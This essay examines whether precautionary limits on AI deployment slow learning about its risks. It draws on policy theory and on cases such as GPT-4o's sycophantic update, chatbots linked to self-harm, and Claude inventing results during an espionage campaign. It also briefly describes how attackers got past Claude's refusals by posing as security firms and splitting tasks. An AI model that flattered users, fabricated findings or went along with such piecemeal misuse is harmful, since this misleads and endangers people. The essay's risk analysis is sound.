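# Does restricting AI deployment as a precaution slow learning about its risks?

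## The argument and the terms it uses

Critics of tight advance limits on AI claim that restricting the use of AI systems before they have caused harm slows the discovery of what harm they can cause. Most of these critics therefore favor letting people use the systems, watching what happens and correcting what goes wrong. Political scientists developed this reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s, in disputes over nuclear reactors and synthetic chemicals, and the same dispute has arisen over medicines and genetic engineering. Defenders of advance limits often grant that people learn something from use. They answer that some releases and some harms are permanent, so waiting has a value of its own. Economists call this option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more.

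### Deployment, restriction and risk

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, and it takes three forms. A public release is open to anyone. The developer can later cut off access to a hosted model, which runs on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. In a limited deployment, only selected users get access. In an internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for real work, including work on its successors, so a model the public has never seen may already be in heavy use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards along similar lines. OpenAI confines models to sealed test environments during research, tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access.

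An advance restriction, which lawyers call "ex ante" regulation, limits deployment before anyone has observed harm. An after-the-fact response, or "ex post" regulation, comes after harm has occurred and can be a recall, a lawsuit, a fine or a new rule. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the same distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they call an intervention precautionary if it rests on anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. They think such an intervention can still be justified but must meet a higher standard.

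A hazard is a capacity to cause harm. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software is hazardous even if nobody asks it to. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given who has access, what they want and which defences are in place. Observed harm is harm that has already happened, such as a hospital being locked out of its own records. Laboratory tests can often establish a hazard, but estimating a risk also requires knowledge of users and their surroundings, which advocates of deployment say can come only from use. Observed harm is the firmest evidence, but it becomes available only after people have been harmed.

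Advance restrictions vary a great deal in how much use they leave. Roughly from the most severe to the least:

- A ban on a class of systems. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. A ban on open-weight release alone would be narrower, since the hosted service could continue.
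- Licensing, under which a developer needs permission to build or distribute a powerful model.
- Control over who gets access. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with approval of access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
- Required evidence. The developer must test and document a system before it goes further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) would place such a requirement well before deployment: the company wants structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
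- A company's own rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold of capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.
- A voluntary delay of one release, such as OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of its head of safety systems that Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

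A ban removes nearly all use, and with it nearly all the evidence from use. A required test delays deployment by some weeks or months but produces evidence that might not otherwise exist. Because these effects differ, any claim that "restriction" slows learning must specify the kind of restriction.

### The five premises

Advocates of the argument usually state it in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has five premises.

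1. Some risks show only in use. Testers cannot foresee every user, purpose and setting, so certain failures come to light only when people start to rely on a system. The evidence here is the record of AI failures that surfaced after release, together with the question of whether better testing would have caught them.

2. Restriction reduces use. This sounds like a truism and isn't one. A company may go on using a model that it keeps from the public, and people who cannot get one model may turn to another. The models that AI companies used internally but withheld from the public in 2026 put this premise under the most strain.

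3. Other sources do not replace the lost evidence. Laboratory tests, controlled trials, simulations and basic research all produce evidence about risk without any public release. Medicines are the awkward case for this premise, because there the barrier to sale is what makes companies run trials in the first place.

4. Someone would see the evidence and act on it in time. Use teaches nothing if nobody records what happens, traces the harm to its cause and has the power to respond. The history of industrial chemicals bears on this, along with the long dispute over who must supply the missing data.

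5. The harm that people suffer while learning is smaller than the harm that the learning lets them avoid. Economic models of learning address this premise directly. So does the question of which AI releases a developer can undo, and so does the experience of genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments and later resumed them.

If the premises about risks in use, reduced use and missing substitutes all hold, restriction slows learning about risk. A person can accept this factual conclusion and still favour restriction. The policy conclusion, that AI should not be restricted, also requires that somebody acts on the evidence in time and that the harm done in getting it is tolerable. Much of the public argument confuses the two conclusions. Critics of restriction show that use is informative and assume that the policy follows, while defenders point to a possible catastrophe as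 though it showed that use is uninformative.

The premises are also matters of degree. Using a system might reveal a tenth of what matters about it or nine tenths, and this might take a week or twenty years.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent a decade on the argument. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* defending an article in which he had argued that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote that he did not think the accident refuted this thesis. To him, the fact that accidents happen suggested that risk is a part of life.

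Wildavsky gave the full version in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience means learning from error how to recover in better shape. He thinks resilience is usually the better strategy and that it works through trial and error. People try something on a small scale, some attempts fail, and the failures show where the danger lies. He contrasts this with "trial without error", his name for a criterion he found in the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until their developers had solved the problems they create. Wildavsky objects that those problems are partly unknown, and that people discover some of the unknown ones through trials. Forbidding trials stops the errors, but "there is also less new learning", in a line that the essay *Carrying the Fire*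 reprints.

Wildavsky based his second argument on the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who had found that populations in stable, benign environments were worse at absorbing chance extremes of climate, even though their numbers fluctuated less. Wildavsky inferred that a society that suppresses every small shock may lose its ability to cope with a large one. This argument is separate from the one about information, because a society could know everything about a danger and still lack practice in coping with it.

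Wildavsky put conditions on his argument that people who cite him tend to omit. He described trial and error as courting small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones, so the trials have to be small. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He considered anticipation the right strategy when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and leaned towards resilience when either condition is missing. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that reacting to trouble would no longer be enough if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe. One would then need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover".

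The condition about size is the hardest to apply to AI. A trial is small only if something limits it, such as a cap on users, a restricted set of tasks, or an off switch. Without such a limit, the people running the trial have to know beforehand that its errors will be minor, which is part of what they were running the trial to learn.

### The argument as people now make it about AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and long-standing advocate of what he calls permissionless innovation, applies Wildavsky's reasoning to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He writes that precaution does damage because "it derails the so-called learning curve". When the law discourages experiments, people make fewer mistakes to learn from, and designs improve more slowly. He prefers to rely on remedies after the fact, such as liability suits, class actions, consumer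 protection law and agencies' power to order recalls. He would also put the burden of proof on critics, who would have to show by risk analysis that a danger is real.

Thierer's learning curve includes both learning how to make products cheaper, faster and more useful and learning about their risks. Most of his examples are about improving products, and a restriction can greatly slow product development while doing little to slow learning about risk. His more relevant point here is that advance rules may address problems that never arise and overlook unexpected harms, which "only experience and experimentation" bring to light. He also doubts that advance rules loosen when the evidence improves, citing a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once.

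He makes a wide exception, accepting the most extreme precautionary controls where potential harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life and limb. He thinks autonomous weapons already meet that test and that some algorithmic profiling by police may. Read literally, the "or" in that list means any one condition is enough, so the exception covers any AI system whose release nobody can undo, provided the harm it could cause is of some size.

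In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor start from the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will take decades to spread through the economy. They draw on two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come after. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to determine before deployment. They think liability works better, though it is hard to apply when the cause of harm is uncertain and it may deter developers. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit damage when it occurs, which has to be built partly in advance.

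They use cases to support the point about testing. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave physicians too many false alarms. One of its training inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do when they suspect sepsis. In validation, the model was therefore partly relying on physicians' own suspicions. The failure shows that testing can miss problems that appear in use. But an outside auditor with access to the list of inputs might have caught this mistake, so the case is weaker evidence that only use could have revealed the problem.

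Other parts of the same essay complicate the argument. The authors describe how self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the technology. The loop took more than two decades because concern for safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, so restriction did slow learning, as the argument predicts. But by their account Waymo, which deployed conservatively, ended up with the best safety outcomes, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They say regulators played a small but helpful role by gathering evidence, setting standards and keeping the threat of revocation in the background.

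Narayanan and Kapoor compare social media with cars to explain why some harms get a faster response than others. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a recommendation algorithm is extremely hard to attribute, the research remains contested after many years of enormous use, and regulators have been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some applications of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to consider how any AI policy would affect the evidence available. A policy can increase or reduce that evidence. Open-weight models help outside researchers study risks, but the use of a proprietary model may be easier to monitor.

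Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that regulation would be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene in time, though as of 2025 they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks. Their 2026 essay grants that testing before deployment could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. But they argue that this gain is limited because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Restricting the leading models therefore gives defenders only months, which help only if someone uses them to repair software or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

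OpenAI has adopted a version of the argument as company policy. It calls this policy iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using the experience of each to guide the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the policy on a view of how AI progresses. If a world-changing system were to appear in one jump, the only way to prepare would be to practice on weaker systems by treating them with more caution than they warrant. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. If systems instead improve steadily, lessons from each one can be applied to the next, and the company writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that iterative deployment also gives society time to adapt and gives people useful tools.

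The company limits the policy in the same document. It foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and for those it mentions testing in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has produced instead of the AI itself. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. That caveat matters because evidence from use is about the model in use, so iterative deployment makes the next model safer only to the extent that the two are alike. OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) calls the company's old worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" and credits the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment. One false alarm about a weak model supports the claim that people judge risks badly before release, but it is little evidence of whether they will overestimate or underestimate the risks of a strong one.

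Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof in the company's policy. Fortune (2025) reported that he read the 2025 statement as tipping the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, objected to taking the risk at all. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) argues that, given a decent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. MIRI also criticizes OpenAI for writing as if the only meaningful evidence came from companies that build and deploy. MIRI's first objection is to the premise about tolerable harm and its second is to the premise about missing substitutes, so either could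 be right without the other.

OpenAI's stated position has since moved somewhat closer to that of its critics. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) reports that the company now promises to err on the side of caution when in doubt and to loosen restrictions as evidence grows. In November 2026 its leaders went further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that every laboratory should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The company still defends learning from use, but under this proposal the developer would have to produce some of the evidence first.

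### What the precautionary principle requires

The opposing tradition is called the precautionary principle, and its versions differ so much that an argument against one may not apply to another. Under the weakest version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. This permits action without specifying which measures to take. Governments adopted similar wording in the Rio Declaration of 1992, but limited it to cost-effective measures.

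A firmer version of the precautionary principle, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, makes precaution a duty. The participants declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. Druzin and colleagues argue for a similar duty in AI. They argue that the principle is part of general international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate against the possibility of human extinction, even though there is no agreed estimate of its probability. Their version leaves open whether this regulation should be a ban, a licence or a reporting rule.

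The strongest version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof by forbidding anyone to introduce a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe. Thierer describes and attacks this version, and the argument from learning is strong against it. If some of the proof can come only from use, and the rule forbids use until the proof exists, no developer can satisfy the rule, however safe the product. A regulator can avoid this problem by accepting evidence from trials or allowing limited use, but that makes the rule a weaker version of the principle. The argument has less force against weaker versions, since a requirement to monitor early users closely is also a precautionary measure and adds to what people know.

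The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks the strong principle is paralysing because every choice carries risks. Regulation creates its own risks by removing a useful product or driving people to a worse substitute, so a rule against creating risk forbids the regulation as well as the thing regulated. He argues that people fail to notice this because they attend to some risks and overlook others. In the case of AI, a regulator who withholds a model that finds software flaws denies it to attackers, but also to people who would have used it to repair their systems. A principle of avoiding risk doesn't help the regulator decide which danger to prefer.

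Sunstein makes an exception where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. His "anti-catastrophe principle" calls for special precaution against that outcome, with attention to the precaution's costs and the risks it creates. So three of the best-known critics of precaution, Wildavsky, Thierer and Sunstein, all allow it where the harm would be catastrophic. Their disagreement with people such as Druzin and colleagues is narrower than it looks, because it concerns which AI systems belong in the exception and how much evidence of catastrophic potential is needed to include one.

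### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

Both sides cite the dilemma with good reason. Supporters of early restriction stress that control becomes harder with time. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time people properly understand the effects of AI systems, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders achieves most at the beginning, when officials know least, and little after the disease has spread. On this view, the case for strong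 measures can weaken as the evidence improves. Opponents of early restriction stress how little is known at the start. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology governance, write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and overlooked the real danger of boilers exploding.

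Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not side with the opponents. They write that waiting is itself a decision, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. They think the dilemma as usually posed is false, because a legislature can revise its rules as it learns. This is right in principle, but they admit that in practice institutions prefer stability and rules tend to persist, as Thierer's figures from Deloitte also suggest. Kolt and colleagues add that the main frameworks for governing AI contain procedures for amendment but do not specify what information would trigger a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the European Union would have to learn before it added a system to the AI Act's high-risk list or removed one.

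A toy calculation shows how much depends on how fast knowledge grows and control shrinks. Let *u* be the amount of use, from 0 for none to 1 for saturation. Let K(*u*) be the share of a system's risks that people understand at that point, and C(*u*) the share of the harm that they could still prevent by acting. Action can then achieve roughly K(*u*) × C(*u*). Suppose that understanding comes only from use and that control declines steadily, so that K = *u* and C = 1 − *u*. The product peaks at *u* = 1/2 and is zero at *u* = 0 and *u* = 1, so a ban before any use and a response at saturation would both achieve nothing.

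Suppose that tests reveal a quarter of the risks before deployment and use reveals the rest. The peak then moves down to *u* = 1/3. If tests reveal half, it moves to zero, because the loss of control from use outweighs the gain in knowledge from the start. If all knowledge again comes from use but control is lost more slowly, as in C = 1 − *u*², the peak moves up to about 0.58. That curve is closer to a hosted model, whose owner can still withdraw it. For an open-weight model, the developer's control falls almost to nothing at the first download, so there is hardly a later point worth waiting for.

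The calculation leaves out the harms and benefits to people while use grows. It also treats the loss of control as given, which Collingridge did not. He had little faith in better forecasting and advised choosing technologies and decisions that people can still correct easily after the technology has spread.

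## AI risks that appeared only after release

Several AI systems have failed in ways that became known only when people used them. These failures are relevant to the first premise, that some risks appear only in use, and to the fourth, that someone acts on the evidence in time. As with Epic's sepsis tool, better testing before release might have caught some of them, so what the developer had tested matters, as well as who noticed the failure and how quickly.

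### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This habit of agreeing with users at the expense of what is true or good for them is usually called sycophancy.

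OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It ran the model on stored sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. The model generally did well on the stored questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and user data, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

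OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback therefore helped cause the problem, because it measured what people liked.

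OpenAI detected the problem quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full rollback was complete about five days after users first received the update. OpenAI could reverse it this quickly only because it hosts the model.

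OpenAI's sycophancy case is good evidence that someone can act in time, but weaker evidence that the risk could be discovered only through use. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, even though staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. It began adding such tests after the rollback, and could have done so before the release. A developer can also run a new model on old conversations to forecast how it will behave.

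The A/B test is evidence against the view that use alone reveals a model's risks. Real people used the flattering version before the launch, and their data made it look better. Sycophancy was too common for a small group to miss by chance, so a larger test with the same measurements would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Use did teach OpenAI how much people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company describes this as one of its biggest lessons and says it had not seen as much of this reliance even a year earlier. No test of a model could show it. The reliance also makes flattery riskier, because flattery that would only annoy someone fixing a spreadsheet could endanger someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. But OpenAI could have learned about it from conversations with the older version, without releasing the new one.

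### Reports of delusion and self-harm

The most serious reports about chatbots concern people who became delusional or harmed themselves after long conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a milder case from the April update, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over months of use.

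OpenAI was testing its models' answers about suicide before release, but tests made up of single questions or short exchanges cannot easily reproduce months of conversation with one troubled person. In the month of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This case supports the first premise better than the GPT-4o update does. Simulated long conversations might have exposed the weakness, but a tester would have had to guess that people would use the product this way.

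Detection was also slower and depended more on outsiders. Relatives found the conversations afterwards, and lawyers and journalists made them public. Such reports can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a dangerous answer, but they are weak evidence of how often chatbots make people ill, because hundreds of millions of people use them and some would have become ill anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of some 800 million people. The estimate covers users who showed these signs whatever the cause, so it could include people the chatbot harmed, helped or did not affect.

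### Misuse that companies found by watching accounts

Misuse fits the first premise better, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

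Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into small tasks, each of which looked harmless on its own. A test that checked one request at a time would have missed the pattern. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the following ten days, its staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. They then improved their classifiers, the smaller AI systems used to detect harmful use. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot work out how long it ran before anyone noticed.

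The investigation also showed that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. Evidence from use can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it.

The discovery came in time for Anthropic to stop the accounts it found, but not to stop the method from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the method had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one set of break-ins, criminals stole a key that gave access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers also learn from using AI, and they had less than a year to do so between the two reports. The method might have spread even faster without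 the first report, but nobody has a comparison that would show whether it would have.

The later report also says that, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers), Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class. The company attributes this to the models' safeguards. That may be right, but Fable had been open to the public for only about two of the months covered, so the absence of other cases is weak evidence so far.

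OpenAI monitors accounts in a similar way. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article dates from July 2025, so the campaign was more than a year old when OpenAI exposed it, though the operators may have started using ChatGPT later.

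Monitoring also unexpectedly revealed information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. The information came from updates that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write for their bosses, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. It was more about Russian propaganda than about AI. OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled those of the years before AI, with some of the work made easier. OpenAI did not allow access from Russia, but the operators got around this restriction with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

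A company can see only what happens on its own servers, so it can't see how people use an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, in which case each developer sees only part of what they do.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Before the release, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards for rewards. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that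 they found no universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic expected people to find smaller bypasses and had said that making any model fully robust was probably impossible.

Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards almost immediately, and the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

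Anthropic then tested how much the bypass would help an attacker. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. On this evidence, the bypass added almost nothing to the risk, since an attacker could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other people could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

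The government had the evidence within days and acted on it quickly, but neither it nor the industry had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. A fast response doesn't satisfy the fourth premise if the people responding can't tell a minor fault from a grave one. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on at least the first of these.

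During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access resumed on 1 July, after 19 days.

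This is partly a case of release exposing what testing had missed. But the people who found the bypass were researchers looking for one, and a developer can give such people access before release. Anthropic has now promised designated government partners expanded early access to its models and their safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon and the government also kept learning about this fault during the suspension. They studied the report, compared models and tested the new classifier while no member of the public could use Fable 5. They lost 19 days of evidence about ordinary customers, some of which would have been useful because the rate of false alarms depends on what those customers ask for.

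### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

The best general argument for the first premise is arithmetical. If a harm strikes each user independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* users all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that gives a trial of *n* users at least a 5 percent chance of showing no harm satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If none of *n* users is harmed, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

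If a trial with 3,000 users finds no cases of a harm, the rate of that harm is probably below one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, there is a 97 percent chance that a trial of this size will include no cases. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs about 300,000 users. Few developers could recruit that many people for a trial, so rare harms tend to appear after release.

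By the same arithmetic, the argument justifies only a limited release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in 2025 at 500 million people a week. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would affect about 5,000 of them. A release to 300,000 people, or 0.06 percent of that audience, would harm about three and would still probably reveal the problem. To find a harm this rare, a developer needs far more people than a laboratory can provide, but only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

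That holds only if people recognise the harm and report it. If one victim in ten reports it, the developer needs 3 million users instead of 300,000. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which is false for deliberate misuse. Attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works, so 1,000 hours without a universal bypass of Fable 5 do not show that the chance of one in the next hour is at most 3 in 1,000.

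Harms are hardest to detect when they also happen to people who don't use the product. Suppose a chatbot causes a new and unmistakable injury in one user in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 users are enough to make at least one case likely. Now suppose the chatbot instead raises the share of users who become depressed in a year from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The extra harm is again one in 1,000, but nobody can tell which cases the chatbot caused. Researchers would need about 270,000 users and as many comparable non-users to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

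### When wide use fails to teach

Loneliness is a harm of this kind, since it was common long before chatbots. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a study, done with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33 percent of participants had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

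The sample is large and covers real use, but the correlation between AI companion use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations: AI companions may make people lonelier, lonely people may turn to AI companions, or something else, such as an unhappy home, may lead to both. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot show which is correct. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports on an international study that linked young people's wellbeing more strongly to circumstances such as safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A larger survey of the same kind would measure the correlation more precisely but would not identify its cause.

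Other evidence from ordinary use also leaves cause and effect unclear. In Australia, YouGov (2026) found that loneliness fell from 39 percent in September 2025 to 29 percent in May 2026, while people were turning to chatbots in more personal ways. Alone, this trend might suggest that chatbots relieve loneliness, but a Stanford study of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for designing and talking to artificial characters, seems to point the other way. People with few social ties who used it to make virtual friends had a poor sense of wellbeing, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). However, they may have felt that way before they signed up.

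Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because it shows which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The researchers also recorded major life events and found that talking to a chatbot did not make people less lonely, as The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports. Even so, an unrecorded change could have come before both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

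Random assignment deals with this problem, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. They enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start, including in how lonely they were.

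Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by about 0.10 standard deviations. People in that group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some described asking friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect is small, and the researchers found no significant change in emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. The results are all self-reported, and participants knew which group they were in. The study was also not a trial of AI companions, since 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It is still much better evidence about cause than the Gallup survey, though its sample was about one twenty-fifth of the size.

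The trial was possible only after deployment, because nobody can take AI away from people who have never had it. But it answered a question that years of unrestricted use had left open, and it did so by randomly assigning volunteers to a temporary restriction. A developer could do something similar at launch, before everyone has access, by choosing the first users of a new feature by lottery and comparing them with the people who had to wait.

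Slow harms are also hard to study, because two weeks is too short to measure how ten years of chatbot use affect someone who started at twelve. In the trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer showed larger reductions in loneliness, but the amount of time they spent on it each day made no difference. One explanation from Zhao and colleagues is that people gradually make AI part of their routines. If so, a study of new users would underestimate the effect. Differences in how competent and independent people felt were not significant at the end of the two weeks and appeared only in a survey two weeks later. By then, only 76 percent of the two-week group and 66 percent of the comparison group remained, so the later results are less reliable.

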